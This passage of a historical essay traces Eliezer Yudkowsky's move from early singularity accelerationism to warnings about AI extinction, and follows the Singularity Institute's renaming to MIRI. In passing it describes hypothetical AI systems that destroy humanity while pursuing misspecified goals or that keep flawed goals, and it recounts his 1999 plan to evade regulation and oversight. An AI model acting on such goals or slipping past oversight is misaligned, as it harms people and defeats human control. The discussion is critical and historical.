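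In the column, Horgan doesn't mention Yudkowsky, whom he once mistook for Kurzweil's disciple. He describes a "cult" of people who seek acceleration, and includes in it Kurzweil, Altman, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and the effective altruists who supply its "intellectual cover". But many effective altruists worry that AI will cause a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky had just published a book in which he asks everyone to stop. This time Horgan did not attribute Kurzweil's views to Yudkowsky, but his description of the movement leaves no place for its best-known dissenter.

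Three days later the New Statesman reviewed that dissenter's book. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) never mentions Kurzweil, but it places Yudkowsky in the TESCREAL bundle and emphasises his connections. Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute early funding, and Altman has suggested that Yudkowsky deserves the Nobel Peace Prize. Watkins also notes that Yudkowsky went from delight at the prospect of superhuman minds, to hope that people could align them, to despair. The review is useful as a history of influence, and it would be hard to explain today's AI companies without that history.

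He thinks Yudkowsky's real subject is death. He quotes the eulogy Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 for his brother Yehuda, who had died at nineteen, and mentions that Yudkowsky gave $1,800 to his own institute in Yehuda's memory. He also cites the critic Frank Kermode, who thought that people invent apocalypses to give history the beginning, middle and end that a life has.

Yudkowsky's grief was real, and it may well explain why, as a young man, he put his hopes in machines that could abolish death. It is harder to see how it explains his warning, which took those hopes away. If Watkins replied that a fear of dying had grown into a fear of everyone dying, the theory would fit whatever Yudkowsky believed, which is also the weakness of the religion label. There is also some evidence against an "overwhelming fear" in what Yudkowsky told Horgan. He said that even his wish for a very long life was "an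 abstract want by induction", meaning that he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow.

Watkins admits that he "can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all", and adds that Yudkowsky was never writing about that. This second claim is hard to accept, since Yudkowsky's book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

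## Yudkowsky's move away from his early accelerationism

Watkins traced Yudkowsky's path from delight through hope to despair. Yudkowsky recorded what he believed at each stage, and when he stopped believing it, in essays, plans and mailing-list messages he published at the time and in a 2008 series of blog posts about his mistakes. The two kinds of source need to be treated separately because he wrote the blog posts with hindsight.

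### What he wrote between 1996 and 2004

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" to a mailing list in November 1996 (*Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, 1996). The essay was meant to emphasize how incomprehensible smarter-than-human minds would be and to explain why discussing life after the singularity was futile. It also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

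This was the singularity in Vinge's sense, and Kurzweil's curves played no part in Yudkowsky's conversion to it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) identified the sentence that had converted him as one on page 47 of a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*.

Two weeks after the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996) to defend himself against the charge that he worshipped the singularity. He argued that a mind that can ask why it has a goal can drop goals that have no justification. For example, someone crossing a room to fetch a tissue for an itch has no reason to cross it if there is a tissue within reach. Most chains of reasons end in something that evolution or upbringing put there, which Yudkowsky did not count as a justification. But he thought there might be a goal that justifies itself, as some philosophers think there is a First Cause, and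 he saw no reason why it should hold for one mind and not another. Superhuman minds, which he called Powers, would automatically question all their goals and look for the self-justifying one, and so "the Powers will be ethical". He thought it unwise to give machines fixed rules of conduct, since the rules could get in the way.

He also said that if human lives had no objective meaning, then ethically speaking he did not care whether people got "ground up for spare atoms". He believed their lives did have meaning, so he didn't expect this to happen.

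By September 1998, Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart, because simple efficiency might require it. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He wrote that his commitment to the singularity hardly changed as the probabilities varied between 0% and 90%. At about nineteen, he had already described the outcome he now warns about, and he still recommended going ahead. His enthusiasm no longer depended on whether people survived. Kurzweil, whose optimism is about people, has never held a view like this.

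Yudkowsky expressed the same attitude in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), where he wrote, "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors."

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to bring about the singularity by building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can repeatedly redesign itself, using the intelligence it gains each time. He thought that AI was the best route to the singularity and that nanotechnology, which would let people build weapons atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. His target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. He stated explicitly that these were deadlines in a plan to change the future, not predictions.

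Yudkowsky planned for volunteers to write the core of the AI as open-source software. An industry would grow around it by selling tools that helped programmers find bugs and write code more cheaply. A non-profit "Singularity Institute" would start with one or two full-time developers, and he hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for most of it. He wanted politicians not to interfere, and owners of supercomputers either to believe in the project or to deliberately ignore it when it was time to run the final program. He wanted supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. He thought certain laws might force the programmers to move to Australia or even China.

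Yudkowsky's plan defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and so prevented the singularity for ever, whereas a war that killed billions "would probably count as at least a partial failure". The seed AI would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. Its makers did not need to give it a goal, because Yudkowsky expected it to find a better one than they could.

After Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note to the plan saying that the institute no longer intended to create an industry or work in the open, because a private research team might be able to build a seed AI with fewer resources. The institute was founded to build that AI, so it was accurate that year to describe it as a group trying to bring about the singularity.

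A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated the machine's goals as a design problem. He wrote that both success and failure could have arbitrarily large consequences and that the future of humanity was at stake. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI being stupid or misinformed, since it would fail as the AI improved. But he remained hopeful. He discussed a sceptic's example of an AI that is told to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into computing material, killing everyone. He replied that the example has force only because everyone who hears it knows that this would be unfriendly. People evidently have something in their heads that makes such judgements, he argued, and if an AI fully understood it, its designers might not have to compromise at all. He held that a perfect Friendly AI would do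 the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. The paper's table of contents puts a minus sign beside both regulation and relinquishment in its list of policies and their effects.

By 2004 Yudkowsky had lost most of his optimism about the technical work. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divided it into three problems: keeping an AI's goal stable while it rewrites itself, choosing something nice for it to do, and designing a framework for the goal that does not automatically wipe out humanity. He wrote of the third, "This is the hard part." For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He thought destroying humanity was easier than building Friendly AI, and that Moore's Law made only the destruction easier each year, because more computing power lets people succeed by trial and error without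 understanding what they are doing. Kurzweil counted the same trend as progress towards a good future, but Yudkowsky had come to see it as lowering the skill needed to cause a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky also changed his mind about where an AI should get its values. In 1996 he had expected it to discover what was right for every possible mind, but he later proposed that it learn its values from people. The first superintelligence should give humanity what it would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, he would want box B if he knew more. The AI should act only where people's improved wishes agree, and be much more willing to prevent things than to impose them. If the wishes were too confused, an immature AI should stop and call a programmer.

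By 2004, Yudkowsky had abandoned the belief that almost any superintelligence would be good enough. He still imagined finding the money and staff to build one and launch it before someone more careless did.

### What he remembered in 2008

In the posts, Yudkowsky refers to his younger selves by year, as "Eliezer1996" or "Eliezer2001". In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he recalls that his parents used to play down intelligence and praise experience, and that he concluded that they underrated intelligence. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought they were refusing to face how much intelligence matters. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee, so superintelligence must imply "supermorality".

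*Raised in Technophilia* (2008) describes Yudkowsky's childhood, in which scientists and engineers were the good side and people who wanted to regulate them were the bad one. To him, anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits seemed to be seeking applause or preparing a ban. Then, in 1997 or 1998, he heard fellow enthusiasts argue that nanotechnology would be easy to manage, citing unassailable walls made of a diamond-like material. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had had the advantage over defence since 1945. While caught up in winning this argument, he noticed for the first time that the survival of all intelligent life from Earth was in danger.

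Yudkowsky decided that people had to develop AI at full speed so that they would have it before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to do this and now had a new reason, but he did not go back and reconsider all his earlier conclusions.

By his own account, Yudkowsky's next idea, Friendly AI, did not slow him down either. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he compares himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt because, although he would admit that car crashes kill people, his own death is not quite real to him. Yudkowsky did wear a seat belt, but he thought the future was indestructible. He believed that if humanity got past nanotechnology, the singularity would happen and would be too intelligent to go wrong.

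In late 2002 Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He says he then understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he had good reasons for taking the risk. He thought it would be self-flattering to say he had almost destroyed the world, but he didn't excuse himself for having written no code, since he had proposed to build the AI and run it. He stopped and began telling people he was not ready to write an AI, an admission that he says lost him a lot of status among people who wanted to build one.

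Readers immediately asked what would follow from stopping. One of them, whom another commenter addressed as Shane Legg (later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind), thought the new strategy was risky too. He argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important, and that whoever waited for a solution was unlikely to be first, since solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI. Another commenter answered that there is no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing that the place is good. Both men took for granted that someone in their circle might build such an AI, so much of the earlier race mentality remained after Yudkowsky's change of mind.

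### The argument he gave up

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) sets out how he had tried to prove that building a superintelligence was right, even to someone who doubted that anything was right. If life has no meaning, every outcome has the same value, so it makes no difference what anyone does. That case therefore cancels out of the decision. Write p for the probability that life has meaning, and U for the value of an outcome if it does. The expected advantage of building a superintelligence over not building one is

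p × [U(build) − U(don't build)] + (1 − p) × 0.

Whether this is positive doesn't depend on p, as long as p is above zero, so people can act as though life has meaning without knowing that it does. The young Yudkowsky then reasoned that humans had failed to discover the meaning and needed a superintelligence to do it for them. On this reasoning, someone who objects that it would kill everybody must mean either that killing everybody is right or that nothing is, and in the second case he has no grounds for telling people not to build it.

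Yudkowsky's early argument correctly set aside the possibility that nothing matters, since building a superintelligence would then be no better or worse than not building it. But the argument left out the case in which some things really are better than others and the machine doesn't act on that. Let p be the probability that some things really are better than others, and q the probability that, if so, the machine does what is right. Count the result as +1 if it does, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 if nothing matters or nobody builds it. Building then has an expected value of p(2q − 1). With p at 0.5, this is +0.4 if q is 0.9, and −0.4 if q is 0.1. Yudkowsky had shown that p could not change the sign of the answer, but he had assumed without argument that q was 1.

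Yudkowsky later traced the assumption to how he had understood the word "should". He had thought of it as a kind of pure compulsion that would bind any mind that worked out what it should do, and he had never noticed that he was also assuming this was what people mean by "right". But a machine might understand perfectly what people mean by "right" and have no goal that makes it act accordingly. He had also thought of value as a substance that a meaningless world would lack. Only differences between outcomes can affect a choice, so the possibility of a meaningless world would have just as little effect on the decision if everything in that world were worth exactly 100.

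In a message of December 1996, Yudkowsky expected a mind that could rewrite itself to examine its goals and throw out the bad ones. He later argued the opposite on his own website. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. Minds that can rewrite themselves should likewise tend to protect the goals they have. If he is right, such a mind would judge any new goal by its existing ones, so a mistake its makers put there would probably stay. Yudkowsky presents this only as a rough argument, and it doesn't prove that no machine will ever reform itself, but it does remove his earlier reason for expecting all of them to.

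An obvious objection in 1997 was that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic. Yudkowsky replied that, by similar reasoning, nothing should exist, since a thing can come only from another thing, and yet things do exist. He concluded that morality, existence and consciousness were three linked mysteries that humans could not solve, perhaps because the solution involved unknown physics. He saw this as one more reason to build a mind that could solve them. In 2008 he concluded that people cannot plan around something they do not understand, because the part they do not understand may include whatever makes the plan fail.

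Yudkowsky was no longer certain that advanced AI would be good, but he still thought it possible. When he listed for Horgan the ways he could be wrong, he included the possibility that every sufficiently advanced AI would inevitably turn out nice. When he was young, he had thought the machines would be good wherever they came from. Kurzweil's confidence rests on their descent from people, so the failure of Yudkowsky's old proof doesn't undermine it.

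### How far the two records agree

The documents support the main points of Yudkowsky's account. In 1998 and again in 2008, he wrote that he knew at once what he would do with the rest of his life. His belief in supermorality appears in December 1996, a little earlier than the date the 2008 posts give for the full argument. The documents also support one of his least flattering claims, that he changed his reason for wanting speed but kept the conclusion. He called for speed in 1996 without mentioning nanotechnology, and by 1999 nanotechnology was his chief reason for it.

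The collected edition of Yudkowsky's posts describes what he encountered in 1996 as "the concept of intelligence explosion", the idea he now defends. But in 1998 he described Vinge's singularity, where understanding fails. The later wording makes his early views sound closer to his current ones.

The four posts differ more from the earlier documents on extinction. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the entire human race. Someone who read only the posts would conclude that he had overlooked the danger to humanity, or had admitted it without feeling it. The two accounts can be reconciled, since he thought "the Future" was indestructible, and by the definitions in his plan the future could succeed without us. Even so, the earlier documents reflect worse on him, because they show that he saw one version of the danger clearly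 and was willing to accept it.

The accounts also differ slightly on dates. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* puts the decisive moment in late 2002, while Yudkowsky and Ruby's list of the posts on LessWrong, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, puts it in 2003. According to the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligence in 2000, realised in 2001 that it might not be friendly, and realised in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard. The first two dates fit the founding of the institute and the publication of *Creating Friendly AI*. The disagreement of a few months about the third hardly matters, but the book's short account begins in 2000, when he had already been calling for speed for almost four years.

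It is hard to say whether Yudkowsky changed his mind in a single moment. He describes a dam breaking, but his writings from 2001 and 2004, which fall before and after it, would differ in much the same way if he had changed his mind over two years and later remembered it as one day. He himself warned that people reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, and wrote that he did not trust how his present mind put the old pieces together. He had not checked his memories against his old writings: "Don't ask me to read my old writings; that's too much pain."

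Yudkowsky's account of his own conversion is good evidence of what he came to reject. His embarrassing admissions make it more credible, though less so than they would in a plain memoir, because he wrote these posts to teach people how to reason, and an error with a clear lesson suits that purpose better than a confused one. Nobody can check whether the possibility of failure felt real to him in 2001. He wrote then that humanity's future was at stake, and we have only his later word that he didn't quite believe it.

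### Whether the change is a reason to trust him

Yudkowsky's admirers can point out that he understands the case for accelerationism because he once made it himself. They can also point out that he did something rare by publicly abandoning that view when the project he had founded was based on it. He advises others to admit their mistakes too, and told Horgan that people who find one should say "Oops".

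The same history can count against him. In a comment on the 2008 post, a reader called Cormac asked how much, in Bayesian terms, such gross past failures had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current views. He added that Yudkowsky wrote like someone who had never had to admit such a failure. A much ruder commenter said that the great advantage of an untestable position is that nobody can show it to be wrong. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel cited failed early predictions as one reason to defer to Yudkowsky less. A comment on that post linked to Yudkowsky's confession, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.

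*The Plan to Singularity* offers mixed evidence for the charge. Its date of 2010 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky called it a deadline and said it was not the most likely date. He did warn that nanotechnological weapons might arrive by about then, and they did not. But he claimed only that nobody could count on having longer, so preparing for them could still have been reasonable.

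Yudkowsky made a worse mistake about how people would build AI. He wrote that it would take a tremendous amount of brilliant programming and was not a matter of a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. Today's language models rely heavily on a few fairly simple principles and an enormous amount of hardware and text. Kurzweil was closer on this point, despite the faults in his curves. By 2004 Yudkowsky had moved somewhat towards Kurzweil's view, allowing that blind trial and error with enough computing power might produce a superintelligence, though not a safe one.

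The plan also contains a prediction that looks good in 2026. Yudkowsky called source code the natural domain of AI and expected the first profitable systems to be unobtrusive assistants for programmers, which would then speed up work on better systems. A fair account of his track record has to include the predictions that came true as well as those that failed, and it can't count against him that people who made no predictions in 1999 have no failures.

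The LessWrong discussion *what does eliezer yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now* quotes a remark, apparently Yudkowsky's own, that anything from before about 2003 is "me as a kid", where a kid is someone who hasn't yet heard of the research on heuristics and biases. His website more formally calls everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Youth is a fair excuse for the messages he wrote at seventeen, but a somewhat convenient one for a book-length design he published at twenty-one under the name of his institute. His definition also places his errors before the training that was supposed to correct them, so his record after 2003 has to show whether it did.

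The distrust seems partly right. Yudkowsky was once sure that doom would not happen, on the strength of a long abstract argument that no experiment had tested, and he still argues that way. That is a reason for caution about accepting his probability of doom on his authority. But anyone can see the gap in his old proof once it is pointed out, and whether a clever machine must be a good one doesn't depend on who is asking. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to their book, that they wrote the book to cover the whole core argument without outside help. If it does, a reader has little need to defer to them. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, a writer who agrees with about half of the book judges it on those terms, sets biography aside and complains that important steps are missing. The reviewer objects, for instance,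 that the book barely argues for its assumption that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions well and has no long-term goals of its own.

### One biography for two ideas

Yudkowsky's change of view moved the two ideas further apart as arguments. In 1996 he and Kurzweil both welcomed superintelligence, though for different reasons. By 2004 Yudkowsky regarded cheaper computing as a hazard and a good outcome as something people would have to work to achieve. Penguin's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the 2025 book as a call for an immediate halt to development, which goes well beyond anything he wanted in 2004. In late 2002 he had stopped because he was not ready, but he still hoped to become ready, so that episode doesn't explain this second change.

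Yudkowsky's reversal probably encouraged the public to treat the two ideas as one, since he founded an institute to bring about the singularity and now wants to prevent it. In The Argument, a reviewer of a book he co-wrote says that the leaders of today's AI companies "drank deeply" from the Singularitarianism of Yudkowsky and others in the early 2000s, and that some of them truly believe it would be good to replace humans with something better. Yudkowsky spends part of the book rebutting this belief, which is close to the one he held in 1998. If the reviewer is right about the influence, grouping him with the people he opposes is historically accurate, and becomes a misattribution only when someone quotes his early work as his present view.

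Yudkowsky's early work is still easy to find and quote. A robotics blog reposted his meaning-of-life FAQ in September 2002, shortly before he repudiated the views in it. Someone who had read a copy started the LessWrong discussion. This reader thought the FAQ's conclusion looked very logical, but wondered what Yudkowsky believed now that he was so clearly terrified of the singularity. Another reader was delighted to meet someone who shared the old view, and said that Yudkowsky "simply became irrational" and let his emotions guide him.

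## How organisations changed their names and words

By his own account, Yudkowsky gave up his plan to bring about the singularity as fast as possible in late 2002, but the Singularity Institute kept its name until January 2013. For part of that period it listed Kurzweil as a director, and from 2006 it ran a yearly conference where he always spoke. Names, boards, mission statements and terms of sale are less open to interpretation than critics' essays, and some of the institute's records help to make it excusable that critics treated the two ideas as one.

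### Kurzweil on the board

In January 2008 the institute listed Ray Kurzweil, the most famous singularity optimist, as one of its five directors. The others were its co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins, its executive director Tyler Emerson, and Michael Raimondi. Its advisers included Thiel, Aubrey de Grey and Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*. An outsider who looked up these names would have found Kurzweil and Bostrom connected to the same institute.

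There is much less evidence that Kurzweil did anything as a director. Joshua Fox, a long-time follower of the institute, wrote in his short history *The Singularity Wars* (2013) that Kurzweil had served on the board in various capacities up to 2010. Fox took his dates, 2007 to 2010, from Wikipedia. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute when Fox was writing, replied that Kurzweil had probably attended one board meeting at most. Judging by the minutes, Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, and Kurzweil did not know he was a director for most of his time as one. Muehlhauser had arrived only in 2011 and admitted he had no first-hand knowledge of this.

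If this reading of the minutes is correct, Kurzweil's position as a director shows that the institute was willing to use his name, but not that he influenced its work. A journalist who correctly reported that he was a director would have been wrong to conclude that the institute's arguments were his.

Not all of the institute's staff agreed with Yudkowsky either. Ben Goertzel became its director of research in September 2007, according to the wiki page *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He disagrees with the institute's arguments that Friendly AI is needed, according to his entry at the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research. Until 2006, the institute's official purpose had been to create a Friendly AI.

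Kurzweil's website also helped the institute to find readers. In May 2007 KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) announced the institute's new blog. It described the institute as working to make it likelier "that the promise of AI is realized for the benefit of everyone", which would also have fitted Kurzweil's own aims. On the blog that year, Yudkowsky complained about people who mixed up the meanings of "singularity".

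### The Summit

The institute's most visible link with Kurzweil was the Singularity Summit, first held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. It is somewhat unclear who founded the summit. Singularity University's press release about its sale in 2012 (Singularity University, 2012) names the Singularity Institute as the founder in the first paragraph, but names Kurzweil and Thiel further down. Both statements are consistent with Fox's account that the institute launched the event together with Kurzweil.

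Kurzweil spoke at all seven Summits that the institute ran, from 2006 to 2012. In 2008 he debated Horgan on stage, and Yudkowsky is not on that year's list of speakers. Anyone who knew the institute only from the 2008 programme would have come across Kurzweil's ideas and a critic of Kurzweil, but not Yudkowsky, whose ideas the institute existed to promote.

The October 2012 programme suggests that risk from AI was a minority interest. At least three of the 20 speakers worked on the danger from superintelligence or funded such work: Muehlhauser, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who had matched donations to the institute. The others included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, the animal scientist Temple Grandin and the science writer Carl Zimmer.

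That is not a count of worried and hopeful talks, because the speakers often talked about something else. Armstrong presented a study he did with Kaj Sotala on how badly people predict AI. Julia Galef, from a group that had split off from the institute, spoke about teaching people to reason better. Fox recalls that the institute's representatives sometimes explained the intelligence explosion but often digressed into rationality and scientific method. In his opinion, the Summit had always been outside the institute's focus and closer to what Singularity University did.

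The institute described the Singularity Summit differently from year to year. Its description of the 2007 event, which Modha (2007) copied onto his website in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, promised 17 thinkers and "a window of opportunity to shape how we develop advanced artificial intelligence". This is close to Yudkowsky's concern, since it implies that the outcome depends on what people do. Two years later, the institute's press release (Singularity Summit, 2009) called the event a conference on "increasing intelligence and accelerating change", combining two ideas that Yudkowsky had taken care to separate.

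The Singularity Institute told staff of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the Summit made a small profit. The event's main value was in helping to build a movement. Muehlhauser wrote in the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. The institute wanted supporters and a pool of people from whom it could later hire researchers.

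A conference that attracts a broad audience is a sensible way to build a movement, but it makes the movement hard to tell apart from its audience. One reader who commented on Fox's history called it bizarre to have given stage time to people who didn't really agree with the institute. The speakers also included Brooks (2007), Horgan (2008), Shermer (2011) and Pinker (2012), who became known as critics of these ideas. They had seen the institute present itself as the host of a meeting about the future in general. That doesn't prove that any of them got a wrong impression there, and Shermer later separated the two camps quite carefully.

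### The sale of a brand

Singularity University opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California to teach entrepreneurs and executives about fast-moving technologies. NASA (2009) named Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the chairman of the X Prize Foundation, among its founders. The San Francisco Bay Area then had both a Singularity Institute and a Singularity University. The institute had meanwhile dropped "for Artificial Intelligence" from its name in everyday use, which removed the words that distinguished its subject from Kurzweil's.

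On 14 November 2012, Kurzweil's school, Singularity University, announced that it had bought Singularity Hub, a popular website about new technology (Singularity University, 2012). On 6 December it announced that it had also acquired the Singularity Summit, the brand "Singularity Institute" and the address singularity.org. The institute, which had once listed Kurzweil as a director, would continue under another name and help to produce some later Summits.

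Singularity University planned to expand the Summit and organise it around its own eight tracks of study. AI, the subject the institute existed to work on, would share one track with robotics, and the other seven would range from energy to design and entrepreneurship.

Muehlhauser gave two explanations in the same press release. He said the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the institute began to study "the science and ethics of self-improving artificial intelligence". He also said the institute would change its name so that nobody would confuse the two organisations.

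MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January 2013. It said it had agreed to the change as part of the sale, to avoid "brand confusion" with Singularity University. When it asked people about possible names, researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's activities can change, which is a reason to choose a general name. MIRI gave the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as examples. The new name also suited MIRI's move towards technical research, and its mission was to stay the same.

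MIRI's announcement does not declare a break with Kurzweil or say that the institute was distancing itself from broader discussions of the singularity, although the wiki chronology gives that explanation. The announcement mentions the university but not Kurzweil's forecasts. It also does not say that "Singularity" was the partisan word that researchers disliked, though a reader may well suspect it.

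The institute's web address is a further reason for caution. By the summer of 2011 the institute had acquired singularity.org and was sending visitors to a page of questions and answers about the singularity. It still used the address in January 2013. An organisation that had long wanted to escape the word would have been unlikely to acquire that address. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates a move away from singularity.org to early 2012 and explains it as a turn towards safety research, but MIRI's own announcement contradicts the date, so there was no move in early 2012 to explain.

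The change in the institute's work is better documented than any change in its view of Kurzweil. Muehlhauser described it in the newsletter as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute had handed its rationality training to the new Center for Applied Rationality and sold the Summit to the university. It put most of the money from the sale into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", so Kurzweil's school in effect paid for research on a danger that his forecasts relied mainly on the good influence of an open society to contain. In November, Yudkowsky and three mathematically trained colleagues had spent a week on a single problem in the theory of Friendly AI, mostly to find out how large such a team should be, and thought they had produced enough for one to three papers. When MIRI opened its new website in February, it again gave the shift away from movement-building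 as the reason for the redesign.

Fox was pleased that the two sides had settled the matter with money instead of a quarrel. He had noticed confusion among outsiders but no hostility between the two sides. He thought that Singularity University had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, because Kurzweil writes about a transformation in the 2040s and the university taught people about next year's gadgets. Fox said Yudkowsky called this "technoyay". Muehlhauser disagreed. He said that Kurzweil meant accelerating change when he wrote about the singularity, and that the university helped people contribute to that change or at least benefit from it.

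Fox partly gave way, accepting that "singularity" could now simply mean accelerating technological change. He had already heard graduates of the university say "I was at Singularity last week", as they might say "I was at Harvard". He concluded that it was time to stop using the word.

### What the new words gained

The word "singularity" had never been central to the institute's official purpose. None of these statements contains it or mentions a date or a curve. The first four come from the wiki chronology, and the last is MIRI's 2021 wording, as quoted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

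| In use | Main part of the stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| from 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 2010–2012 | Theory of safe self-improving AI, a research community, and better odds of "humanity surviving future technological advances" |
| from 2013 | "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" |
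| 2021 | "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems" |

The institute's tax forms gave readers little reason to mistake it for a branch of Kurzweil's movement, but far more people saw its name than read the forms. The table also shows that "safe" had replaced "friendly" by 2007, and that by 2021 the institute was describing tools for engineers. The change of name did not end the ambition of its early years, since in 2013 it still planned to build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself if that proved necessary.

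Fox noted that the name "Machine Intelligence" avoided two awkward terms, "singularity" and "artificial intelligence". Disappointed investors and scientists had turned against AI around 1990, and Fox had worked for a software company where people avoided the phrase even in private, although one founder had a doctorate in computer science. But the new name could have belonged to any AI laboratory. Someone who knew nothing else about MIRI might have guessed that it was trying to build intelligent machines quickly, which had been its aim in 2000 but was the opposite of what it wanted by 2013.

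"Intelligence explosion" is more informative because it describes a process, machines improving machines. A reader can ask whether that process is possible without taking a position on Kurzweil's curves, and the term doesn't imply a year. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon used it in the title of a 2012 paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which concluded that people can't confidently say either that human-level AI is near or that it is far off. Muehlhauser used the term again in the title of a short book, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, which MIRI published two days after it announced its new name.

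Good's term "intelligence explosion" suggests harm because explosions usually hurt people, although the event he described could end well or badly. Bostrom drew on this association when he compared humanity to children with a bomb. In the passage that The New Yorker quoted, he added that if we hold the device to our ear we can hear it ticking. The comparison assumes the dangerous outcome that the argument about goals has to establish.

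Bostrom had a personal reason to be careful about labels. In 2008 IEEE Spectrum published a chart of people in the singularity debate that marked him as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years. Bostrom objected in a blog comment that the chart also quoted him, correctly, as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. The two forecasts are compatible, since someone could think it more likely than not by 2038 but not by 2033, though "true believer" is an odd label for someone who hedged his forecast. He also rejected what the chart presented as his central argument, that people would one day regret not bringing the singularity about sooner. That was roughly Yudkowsky's view in the 1990s, and if Bostrom's complaint is correct, the chart misattributed it to him.

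Early in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he avoids the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had picked up utopian associations unrelated to his argument. "Superintelligence" refers to a kind of mind instead of a moment in history. Because the term has a definition, people can argue about whether a given machine qualifies without agreeing on when or how such a mind will arrive.

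Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in his book, and the word attracts religious comparisons. Pacific Standard nevertheless titled its review *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*. The reviewer wrote of a "post-singularity world" and compared Bostrom's careful distinctions to quarrels among Christians over whether the Rapture will come before or after the Great Tribulation.

"Superintelligence" also has the weakness, apparent only later, of naming something a company can promise to sell. Altman used Bostrom's term to express Kurzweil's kind of hope when he offered superintelligence as an answer to climate change.

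Another substitute, "existential risk", does not mention machines. Bostrom coined it for dangers to the survival of the human species. Under the definition the Singularity Institute gave its subscribers in 2012, a disaster that killed 99% of people would not count. New research centres adopted the term, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which dates from 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which was getting started when the Singularity Institute gave up its name. The term makes it nearly impossible to mistake a worried person for a hopeful one, but it does not identify the cause of the danger, so listeners need a separate explanation of why computers are considered a threat alongside asteroids.

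The newsletter also slightly revises the institute's history, claiming that the institute had argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI was an existential risk. Yudkowsky's writings from that period do not support this, since the institute first planned to build such an AI quickly.

### The words in 2026

The word "singularity" regained a prominent, hopeful user in June 2025, when Altman published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that humanity had passed the event horizon and that the take-off had begun, though daily life felt much less strange than one might have expected. He described progress as a smooth exponential curve, and he called AI's help to AI researchers an early form of self-improvement. The essay thus combined the three meanings that Yudkowsky had separated in 2007, a mixture Yudkowsky would presumably call "singularity paste". Altman also acknowledged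 the risks, and put solving the alignment problem ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

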